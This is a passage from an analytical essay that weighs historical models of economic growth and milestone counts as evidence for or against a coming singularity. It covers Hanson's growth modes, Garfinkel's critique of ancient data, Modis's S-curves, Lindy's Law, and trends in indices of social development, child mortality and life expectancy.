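where x is the old mode and y the new one. With a equal to 1, this is the plain sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a close to zero spreads it over a long period.

| Mode | Doubling time (four modes, added) | Becomes dominant | Doubling time (three modes, blended) | Becomes dominant |
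|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The best value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting quickly. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better farm tools.

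Both of Hanson's models fit well, with average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the blend. The best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%. But each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so his should fit better even if history had no modes.

Hanson prefers the blended version, but later evidence favours the plain sum. The blended version's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he explained by saying that the world was in the middle of a long transition. If so, growth should have been climbing towards 12% since then. On Roodman's figures, it averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, a doubling time of about 19 years. The sum also did better in Hanson's own check, which used only data up to 1900 to predict growth in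 the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the sum and 22-fold from the blended version.

### What a fourth mode would look like

In the blended model, farming economies doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting ones, and the industrial mode doubles about 140 times as fast as farming. If another mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In Hanson's example, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years, unless it hit some limit first.

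The model is much less definite about when this would happen. Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. By one way of counting them, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996; by another, it would arrive in 2067 or 2075. The four-term version also gives a wide range of doubling times, from under three weeks to four years. A forecast of "2.3 weeks" seems precise only because it uses so few cases. All these figures rest on two or three past transitions, plus an earlier "mode" in which animal brains grew, which had nothing to do with economic output.

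A century of steady growth counts against a coming explosion in the hyperbolic model, because the growth rate should already be rising. It is weaker evidence against a jump in a model of successive modes, where growth is normally steady until shortly before the jump.

For example, suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total growth is 3.1% in the first year and 3.7% in the fourth, a rise too small to notice among ordinary fluctuations. It reaches 12% in the eighth year and 45% in the eleventh. Someone watching only world output would get a few years' warning at most.

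Not every fast-growing industry starts a new mode, though. Hanson notes that such industries almost always slow down as they come up against the size of the economy around them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. He suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or until some technology becomes cheap enough. That would explain why people didn't industrialise in 5000 BCE, but it doesn't let us predict what the next threshold is.

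### What the ancient figures can support

Hanson's modes and Roodman's hyperbola imply different patterns of growth between the start of farming and the start of industry. If growth depends on size, as in Roodman's model, the growth rate should have risen gradually throughout. If farming was a single mode, as in Hanson's, the rate should have fluctuated around one low level. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to determine which happened and concluded that we can't tell from the data.

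The early population figures are mostly guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

Garfinkel then asked what the figures would imply if we believed them. He fitted the equation

population growth rate = a·P^b,

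where P is population and b, like Roodman's B, measures the scale effect. He began with the data for 10,000 BCE and added later observations one at a time. The estimate of b was not clearly above zero until about 1750. Using data up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

The result changes if longer periods are given more weight, which is reasonable because the observations are unevenly spaced. Then b is above zero for most of the record, but this depends mainly on one observation, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when people were first taking up farming. Without it, there is again no evidence of acceleration until about the industrial revolution.

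So a hyperbola fits the full record well in large part because of the last few centuries. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. The same regression would give an estimate of b well above zero, although growth in that world never depended on size. The estimate would reflect only that growth used to be slow and is now fast, which everyone already accepts.

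Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological studies, which estimate past populations by counting remains dated to each period. Most of these show a sharp burst of growth when a region took up intensive farming, often followed by a plateau or decline. That looks more like steps than a smooth curve. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for this question, and Christiano, who debated the essay with him at length, trusted them even less.

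Garfinkel leans towards a one-time change around the industrial revolution, mainly on historical grounds rather than from curve fitting. Most of the prominent economic historians he had read believe in one. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with about thirty times as many people and a similar level of development, produced very few. China's population did surge after 1700, but mainly because potatoes and maize grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat, and incomes probably fell. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, which they burned, ate or fed to animals, and coal removed that constraint.

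### Replies to Garfinkel

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. In Kremer's version of the theory, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, with b equal to 1, and the data seem inconsistent with that. But any b above zero produces a finite-time singularity, and Roodman's own estimate for world output was 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His range for the years before 1700 runs from a slight slowdown with size to an acceleration nearly as strong as Roodman's, so it does little to rule out either view.

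Christiano thought that regressions on yearly growth rates were too sensitive to noise and suggested a cruder test. Suppose population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, implying a starting population of some 20,000 people. The usual estimate is 4 million, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period.

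But this test depends heavily on the population in 1 CE. If that population was large enough that it only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase before 1 CE, from a starting population of a few million. In that case there is no acceleration to explain. Christiano agreed that errors of that size were likely and that the data for this period had lost most of their value as evidence. So nobody can say with much confidence whether growth rose with size between about 5000 BCE and 1700.

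Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than three separate exponentials, and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve. He also thought Britain's lead over China could be chance, since a gap of a few centuries between two regions is small in a process that takes thousands of years. Garfinkel replied that a slow one-time transition would also produce rising growth between 1500 and 1900. I find his reply convincing, and it leaves both sides relying mainly on their views about what makes a good explanation of history.

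Roodman conceded that growth may well come in episodes, but he objected to modelling them as a sum of exponentials. In such a sum, every later mode is present from the start, so a tiny industrial economy would already have been growing among hunter-gatherers. The equations don't explain how one stage produces the next. He added that the step view, taken literally, doesn't avoid a singularity, because a mode in which the economy doubles in weeks would soon give way to one in which it doubles in seconds.

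Davidson argued that bad ancient data barely alter the models' predictions, because any model of this type will forecast acceleration if early growth was slow, but that they do weaken the evidence that the model is right. Roodman's model still put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% when Davidson discarded all data from before 1300, but not when he discarded everything before 1600.

He also built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate of about 3% instead of the higher rate that Roodman's model predicts. The median date for the first year of explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2082, and the 80% range widened to 2035–2870. That range of eight centuries seems to be a fairer estimate of how precisely we can predict the date from the historical record alone.

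Karnofsky replied in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that his conclusions would mostly survive if Garfinkel turned out to be right. He argued that the obvious replacement for a hyperbola is Hanson's series of growth modes, which also points to a dramatic acceleration this century. He granted that his case would be somewhat weaker and that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

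That last concession matters more than he allows, because without a regular pattern, two past jumps suggest that a third is possible, but we can't use them to predict which century it would come in. Garfinkel thought that if the step view is correct, at least one more jump is more likely than not, but he gave no date for it.

### Whether steady growth can stay steady

The forecast of 2% a year has the problem that Roodman pointed to: economists have struggled to explain why growth should be steady at all. In the standard models, technology A improves according to

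dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity and φ, as in Kremer's model, measures how much existing knowledge helps. With a constant L, growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. Robert Solow said of a similar condition in another model that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

The explanation Davidson finds most plausible is that φ is below 1 and the number of researchers has been growing. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ·L/A^(1−φ). For this to stay constant, L must grow as fast as A^(1−φ), and so technology grows at

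n/(1−φ),

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If φ is 0.5, then 1% more researchers each year keeps technology growing at 2%.

This also helps answer Roodman's objection that US population growth slowed while income growth did not. Research effort rose faster than population because a growing share of people went into research and countries such as Japan joined the frontier. But the share of people doing research can't rise forever, and part of the 2% came from changes that can happen only once, such as women's entry into paid work and the spread of schooling. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, and on this model income growth will eventually slow with it. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that models of this kind explain the recent past, and only about 20% likely that some mechanism would keep growth exponential until 2100.

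The outcome is worse if population shrinks. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, pointed out that most growth models assume a constant or growing population, although women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. When Jones presented the work, the rate was 1.8 in the United States and 1.7 across high-income countries. If the whole world follows, standard models imply that living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

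If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year and never recovers, all the research that people will ever do from now on adds up to only 100 years of work at today's staffing. If technology is now improving by 2% a year, it will end up at about three times its present level with φ at 0, four times with φ at 0.5, and a little over seven times even with φ at 1. With a constant population, the percentage growth rate may fade, but technology keeps improving without a ceiling.

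Jones also found that a society can stay trapped on the path to stagnation, even with the best policy, if its government adopts that policy too late. The result assumes that birth rates stay low for centuries, which nobody can know, and that only people have ideas.

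## The case that progress follows an S-curve

In Jones's model, living standards stop rising because the world runs short of people to come up with ideas. People who expect saturation think growth would slow even with plenty of inventors, because any field holds a limited number of useful discoveries and people tend to make the easy ones first. Growth on a logistic curve is slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and at the end, when few discoveries remain.

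Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, has argued for more than twenty years that progress follows an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth is never exponential for long, and that every such trend is the early part of an S-curve. Some of his forecasts were fairly accurate. He fitted a logistic curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when many people feared a catastrophe. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s, and the actual share levelled off close to that before falling as better drugs arrived.

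### Measuring change by the gaps between milestones

To apply the same curve to progress as a whole, Modis needed a measure of change, which has no natural unit. For a study published in 2002, he collected 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He then defined

importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone.

He had kept only the most important milestones, so he treated them all as equally important. The change a milestone introduced is then a constant divided by the time until the next one. If the next milestone comes in half the time, the earlier one counts as twice the change.

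Modis plotted these values against the number of the milestone (first, second, third and so on), because the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Two curves fitted about equally well. One was an exponential and the other was a bell curve, which is what a logistic curve's growth looks like when plotted by itself. The bell curve peaked around 1990. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, puts the underlying S-curve at 50.1% complete in that year. The two curves give very different dates for later milestones:

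| Milestone | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Kurzweil had used the same 28 milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* to argue the opposite. Modis wrote in his update that if the exponential were right, five new milestones should have appeared by 2021, but he had seen none.

The missing milestones are fair evidence against the so-called exponential curve, but in calendar time that curve is a hyperbola, which is more extreme. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total and the curve reaches infinite change around 2022. The missing milestones rule out a singularity in 2022, but they are not evidence against slower kinds of acceleration.

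Modis's S-curves for particular trends have a mixed record. In 2012 he predicted that internet use would level off at 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the European Union, but about nine in ten people in both places now use the internet. He also expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but the economy grew faster in 2023 and 2024 than it did in 2013.

### AI arrives ten years early

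The next milestone on the bell curve was due in 2033, and Modis suggested in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast. He also rebuilt the data, dropping everything before the domestication of fire, which left 14 milestones based on 128 events.

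His latest update, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), uses the same 14. The table lists the last six and the change for each, calculated from his formula and scaled so that the Renaissance equals 1.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 | 1 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 2.8 |
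| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 1903 | 46 | 6.2 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 6.2 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 10 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | ? | ? |

The new fit puts the peak about seven-tenths of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015. Modis expects the next milestone around 2050, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The one after that would come between 2085 and 2092. He forecasts fewer milestones, but the next gap would be about as long as the last one, so the slowdown would become visible only later in the century. He describes the method as a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure.

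The evidence for a peak rests on the last two gaps between milestones on Modis's list. From the Renaissance to modern physics, each gap is less than half as long as the one before. The next gap is no shorter, and the last shrinks by only about 40%, which makes the fitted curve bend. But the last gap, at 28 years, is still the shortest on the list, so by Modis's own measure change was still speeding up when AI arrived.

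The peak has also moved since the 2002 study, which placed it at the Internet. AI arrived early, which shortened the gap after the Internet, raised the Internet's score and pushed the peak later. A new milestone in 2035 would push it later again. Because the method can accommodate a ten-year error by moving the peak, it is hard to refute within a working lifetime.

Whoever chooses the milestones can strongly influence the result. If Modis had split electricity and the aeroplane into separate milestones, the gap between them would be the shortest in the table. He acknowledged in 2012 that he had guessed one of the timelines himself and supplied all the dates for another, and that a third was a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. Of the four main lists in the 2025 study, he co-wrote one and edited another that ChatGPT had produced.

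Modis's milestones, like Kurzweil's, may favour the recent past, an objection he raised himself. He gave the example of someone who told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. If people forget all but the greatest events of earlier ages, milestones will seem to cluster just before the present in any era. Modis conceded that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. He later answered that people do remember the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the period since the Renaissance.

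That is a reasonable answer to the worry about forgetting. But the list could also be wrong at its recent end, where the curve bends. If people haven't yet recognised the importance of something invented in 2005, the list is missing an entry and part of the slowdown isn't real. Modis thinks this is unlikely, because people saw at once that the Internet and AI mattered.

Modis also offers a physical reason to expect a decline. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream is on top, and at the end, when the two have mixed. It is most complex in between, while the cream is swirling. He thinks societies may go through the same rise and fall in complexity. But a cup of coffee left to itself ends up evenly mixed, while the Earth keeps receiving energy from the sun. The analogy also doesn't indicate when the peak would come.

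Modis's point about population is more useful. The number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997 on his fitted curve, about 25 years before the peak in complexity. A newborn takes roughly that long to start contributing. Modis doesn't claim that this timing proves causation, but it fits Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions.

### Inventions that can happen only once

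The economist Robert Gordon reaches a similar conclusion without counting milestones. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870 changed daily life in ways that can't be repeated. Once homes had running water, people no longer had to carry it in buckets. Travel sped up from horse to jet, but passengers today fly no faster than they did around 1960. Heating and air conditioning brought rooms to a comfortable temperature, and changing the temperature further wouldn't make them more comfortable. Gordon thinks computers have changed a narrower part of life, mainly communication, information and entertainment.

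Gordon's ceilings are easier to believe than Modis's because we can identify them without fitting a curve. Once every house has running water, further progress in plumbing is worth little. But Gordon can show saturation only for one need at a time. Someone in 1870 could have made a similar list of finished gains, such as canals and the telegraph, and would not have foreseen air travel or antibiotics. Gordon's history explains why growth from the old inventions has faded, but we can't use it to estimate how many new ones remain.

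In *The future of growth*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017) looks instead at growth rates. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and grows by about 3% now, although it has doubled three times in between. It has doubled four times since 1955, and growth has still fallen by almost half. Vinding argues that earlier in history, that many doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from brief interruptions. Growth may therefore have peaked for good between about 1960 and 1980.

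Vinding calls the probability that growth has peaked "non-trivial" but doesn't say this is the most likely case, and he allows that a new growth mode like Hanson's could still follow. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he adds Gordon's point about low-hanging fruit and notes that many machines are already close to their maximum efficiency. He also wrote there that the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs did not seem to have continued after 2018, which turned out to be wrong.

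World growth has fallen, but saturation may not be the cause. Population growth slowed from about 2% a year to about 1%, which accounts for a third of the drop. Much of the rest comes from the end of the unusually fast growth in Europe and Japan after the Second World War. Growth in output per person has changed far less in countries at the technological frontier, where a technological ceiling should show first.

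The logistic equation gives a rough estimate of how close output per person is to its ceiling. Its growth rate is g(1 − x/K), where x is output per person, K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate far below it. If frontier growth has fallen by a tenth from its early rate, output per person is at about a tenth of its ceiling and can still rise tenfold. If growth has fallen by a third, output is already at a third of the ceiling and can only triple. Measurement errors and business cycles could easily hide the difference between these two cases.

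### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The problem is worse for a trend that hasn't visibly slowed. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 10,000.

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
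| 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

When the exponential has reached 5, the two logistic curves differ by about 4%, although one has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the other. Real data are rarely precise enough to show such a small difference. Anyone fitting the curve also has to estimate the initial growth rate, and a slightly lower rate would hide most of the difference.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) found that S-curves, also called sigmoids, often fit past data impressively but predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. The early part of a curve shows how fast something grows but contains almost no information about what will slow it down.

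Modis's own population forecasts illustrate this. A logistic curve he fitted to world population since 1950 reached about 9 billion in 2040 and was then close to levelling off. Another, fitted to the years from 0 to 2000 using figures 50 years apart, levelled off at 1.75 trillion around 2700. The 50-year steps had hidden the slowdown of the late twentieth century. Modis put the uncertainty at up to 75% either way, but even the bottom of that range is more than 400 billion.

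Modis tried to get around the problem with a rule of thumb. He argued that a growth process that has begun to seriously affect society has usually reached 7 to 13% of its ceiling, so it can grow by a factor of 14 at most. He took this range from US oil production, transistor counts and world population. For transistors, though, he had required the curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, which makes that example circular. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil estimated from the physics of computation that computing could still improve by a factor of trillions.

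### Calling the bend too early

Many people have argued that because growth must end, it is about to end. In May 2026, Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collected examples of this mistake. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that the fall in birth rates would soon slow, but in country after country it continued at the same pace. Year after year, forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook* showed additions of solar power levelling off, but they kept growing. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted flattening curves to AI progress, shortly before a new model exceeded the forecast.

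Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will slow is to understand what drives it. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, so someone who knows how many are susceptible can estimate in advance how large it can get. For trends that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's Law, which holds that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago seems likely to erupt again within the hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago does not.

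In numbers, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of

t/(t + s)

of lasting at least s more. Alexander dates the period of rapid AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. It has an even chance of lasting seven more. He argues that people who expect AI to level off before it becomes dangerous should either present a model of what will stop it or accept this default.

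He is right that "every exponential becomes an S-curve" doesn't tell us when the curve will bend. But he chose his examples because they were forecasts that failed, so they don't show how often people predict a bend correctly, as Modis did for AIDS deaths.

The predictions of Lindy's Law also depend on how we describe the trend. If AI's current period began with the reasoning models of 2024, it is two years old and has an even chance of ending within two more. The long acceleration in world growth lasted for thousands of years, so the law suggests it should have continued. But growth has not accelerated since about 1960, and the law also suggests even odds that this 66-year period will last until the 2090s.

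The geyser example also assumes that we arrive at a random moment, but people start asking how long a trend will last when it has become impossible to ignore, which may be late in its life. The law is a useful check on someone who is sure that the bend is coming next year, but for anything we partly understand, it is a poor substitute for studying the causes.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

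Kurzweil agrees with Modis that every individual technology follows an S-curve. But in his reply, he complained that Modis had confused one technology, the shrinking transistor, with the whole series of technologies that have made computing cheaper.

Suppose each technology in such a chain improves performance tenfold before it flattens, and the next one then takes over. If each takes 20 years, performance grows by about 12% a year on average, and over the long run the chain looks exponential. If each technology takes half as long as the one before, performance reaches a singularity after 40 years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, average growth drops from 12% to 6% and then to 3%, even though every new technology is as big an improvement as the last.

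So we can infer little about the whole chain from the flattening of one technology. In 2012, for example, Modis used US oil production as a case where the S-curve was already clear, and yearly output had been falling for most of the time since 1970. Then drilling companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 output had passed its old peak.

Modis replies that the chain itself follows a larger S-curve. In his model, each technology lasts longer than the one before until the middle of the larger curve, and then lifetimes shorten. A worker who noticed that the product names on the boxes were changing three times as often as before could infer that the technology was about 87% exhausted. Modis applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had lasted longest and its successors about half as long, and concluded that Windows would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10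 later went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

The end of a chain is hard to predict because the next technology usually doesn't exist yet. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander's follow-up essay, lists the discoveries behind today's AI: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Since 1967 each gap has been shorter than the one before. That may not mean the chain is speeding up, because this is another list of milestones, and someone writing in 2060 might not list the last two separately.

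Some chains do end. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of aircraft, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Rockets go many times faster, so physics did not set the limit. A faster aeroplane would have been very expensive, and nobody wanted one enough to pay for it.

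## What GDP and social outcomes can show

The airspeed record has stood since 1976, but flying has become much cheaper and safer since then, so top speed alone is a poor measure of progress in aviation. Measures used as evidence about a singularity have the same weakness. Some must level off even if progress continues, and others might barely change even if progress became explosive.

### Six measures that turn upward after 1800

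Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) explains how he built the chart he used to compare the industrial revolution with other events. The chart runs from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE and uses the six measures listed in the table. He also wanted to include happiness and the quality of social life, but found no figures that went back far enough.

| Measure | Level before 1800 | Basis of the early figures |
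|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25–30 years | A line drawn to match historians' general view |
| Income per person, 1990 dollars | 90–200 | DeLong's estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A drawn line; estimates begin in 1820 |
| Energy use per person | Under 40,000 kilocalories a day | One historian's estimates for the leading regions |
| War-making capacity | Under 1% of the level in 2000 | The same historian's judgement |
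| Share of people living in a democracy | Zero | An assumption; the dataset begins in 1800 |

On linear axes, all six lines stay nearly flat and then turn sharply soon after 1800. Life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years over the millennia before then, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its previous peak.

The agreement between the six lines is weaker evidence than it seems. For life expectancy, poverty and democracy, Muehlhauser had no world figures from before about 1800, so the flat stretch in those three lines is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Two of the other three lines come from the same historian. The chart is good evidence that life in 2000 differed enormously from life in 1700, but it can't show whether growth was already speeding up slowly before the industrial revolution, which Roodman and Garfinkel disagree about.

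### Morris's index of social development

That historian is Ian Morris of Stanford University, who wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He scored the most developed region of the West and of the East on four traits, at intervals from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. Each region could earn up to 250 points per trait in 2000.

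Energy capture covers food, fuel and raw materials. Americans used about 230,000 kilocalories each per day in 2000, so Morris gave the West the full 250 points. He measured organization by the population of the largest city. For information technology, he scored how many people could read, write and calculate, then multiplied that by a factor for the speed and reach of the available technology. The factor for the West is 2.5 in 2000, 0.05 in 1900, and 0.01 in 1800 and earlier. War-making capacity combines the size of armies with the power, range and speed of their weapons. Morris set the West's capacity in 2000 at 50 times its level in 1900. He calls this a "guesstimate" and thinks 100 times is just as plausible.

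The next table shows how many times larger each Western score became in each century.

| Trait | 1700–1800 | 1800–1900 | 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Largest city | 1.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| War-making capacity | 1.4 | 10 | 50 |
| Information technology | 2.1 | 11 | 78 |
| Total score | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Energy capture grew by about 0.9% a year in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so after 1800 it looks like a steady exponential. City growth slowed after 1900. Growth in the total score still speeds up, but two-thirds of the points added in the twentieth century come from war-making and information technology, the traits whose scores relied most on Morris's judgement.

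The total also depends on the year he chose for his scale. Because each trait can earn 250 points in 2000, the fastest-growing traits have tiny scores in earlier years and hardly affect the total. If we use the same estimates but give the West 250 points for each trait in 1900, the total grows 33-fold over the twentieth century instead of fivefold.

Morris argues that errors in the early war scores hardly matter because they are so small on a thousand-point scale. That is a fair defence for his purpose, which was to compare East and West. But testing whether change has accelerated requires the ratio of each century's score to the previous one's, and halving the war score for 1900 would double the ratio of the 2000 score to it.

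For information technology, he considered using Moore's law, the observation that computing becomes twice as cost-effective about every 18 months. The score would have grown more than a billionfold between 1950 and 2000, and the technology of the first moon landing would have been too primitive to register. He rejected this as ridiculous. His 78-fold increase over the whole century is more sensible, but it means the index can't show how fast computing improved.

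Energy use per person appears to have hit a ceiling in farming societies. The Western core reached 31,000 kilocalories per person per day around 1 CE, fell to 25,000 by 700 and did not pass the Roman level until about 1700. China levelled off at a similar level around 1100. Morris thinks this was close to the most energy a farming society could capture, and that the limit held until people learned to turn heat from coal into motion. An observer in 1100 who saw that energy use had levelled off would have been wrong to conclude that it had reached a limit set by nature.

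A measure with no ceiling can also flatten because people have enough. American energy use per person has fallen since the late 1970s, while income per person has roughly doubled.

### Measures that cannot pass 100%

Literacy, child survival and the share of people free from extreme poverty can't exceed 100%. Income and energy use have no such arithmetical limit. Morris counts all adults in the United States as fully literate in 2000, so that part of his information score can't rise, however much schools improve. He notes a similar problem with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income and can't go above 1. The index works better for comparing countries in one year than for tracking progress over time.

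Child mortality shows how a trend changes as it nears a limit, in this case zero deaths. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. With about 132 million births a year, that is roughly 37 deaths per 1,000 births. The rate has fallen by 60% since 1990, when it must have been about 93. The table gives the rates for both years, then the effect of four more halvings.

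| Deaths per 1,000 births | Children surviving to age five |
|---|---|
| 93 (1990) | 90.7% |
| 37 (2024) | 96.3% |
| 18.5 | 98.2% |
| 9.3 | 99.1% |
| 4.6 | 99.5% |
| 2.3 | 99.8% |

Even an explosion in medical progress that ended child deaths altogether would raise global child survival by only 3.7 percentage points, but child mortality could keep halving. Australia and New Zealand are already at about 4 child deaths per 1,000. Getting the rest of the world to that level would prevent about nine in ten child deaths, yet on a chart of survival it would look like a small improvement at the top of an S-curve.

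Charting mortality on a logarithmic axis removes this effect and shows a real slowdown. Mortality fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. Survival was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a year in 2000 but by only about 0.06 points a year in 2024. If mortality had kept falling by 3.9% a year, the gain would still have shrunk to about 0.12 points by 2024, because fewer deaths remained to prevent.

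This slowdown seems to be mostly in how fast existing medicine reaches people, rather than in what medicine can do, which makes it similar to a slowdown in catch-up growth. Most of the deaths have causes that doctors can already prevent or treat, and the highest national rate is 57 times the lowest. UNICEF projects that 27.3 million young children will die before 2030 on current trends. If every country matched the average for high-income countries, 17.4 million of them would live. Births have also shifted towards sub-Saharan Africa, where mortality is highest, and this pulls the world average up even when every country improves.

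### Is life expectancy close to its limit?

Life expectancy is harder to classify because it has no arithmetic upper limit, but one of its main sources of growth, the fall in infant deaths, does. If one child in ten dies in infancy and the survivors live to 80 on average, preventing all those deaths adds about eight years to life expectancy. If only four in a thousand die, it adds about four months. Rich countries have already made most of this gain.

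Forecasts for people now alive also show gains in life expectancy slowing. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimates how long people born in each year will live on average. It uses six forecasting methods and data from 23 high-income countries, according to ADA News' *Life expectancy gains may be slowing for current generations*. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the estimated gain is between two and a half and three and a half months.

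More than half of the slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from trends in deaths under age five. Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* adds that gains would not return to their old pace even if adult and old-age survival improved twice as fast as the researchers forecast. The researchers can't yet know when people born in 2000 will die, but the slower decline in child mortality is already in the records.

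S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied countries with long-lived populations and found in 2024 that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a German summary, gives their estimate that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. Olshansky argues in TIME that clean water, vaccines and better treatments have extended life nearly as far as they can, and that extending it much further would require changing the biology of ageing.

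The limit on life expectancy holds only if nobody learns to slow ageing. Curing one disease at a time adds little to it. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a complete cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, since many of the people it saved would soon die of something else. Medicine could therefore advance greatly while life expectancy rose only modestly.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* accepts that gains in longevity have slowed but gives reasons not to treat the slowdown as final. Longevity is still improving in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease produced decades of gains after the 1960s, when many experts thought that rich countries, having nearly eliminated deaths from infectious disease, could gain little more. People have also outlived several earlier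 estimates of the maximum human lifespan.

The more ambitious hope is to treat ageing directly. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* points to experiments in which silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that even modest success in people could lead to much larger gains, because each treatment might keep patients alive long enough to receive a better one. Their remaining life expectancy would rise as they got older if medicine added more than a year to it for every year that passed.

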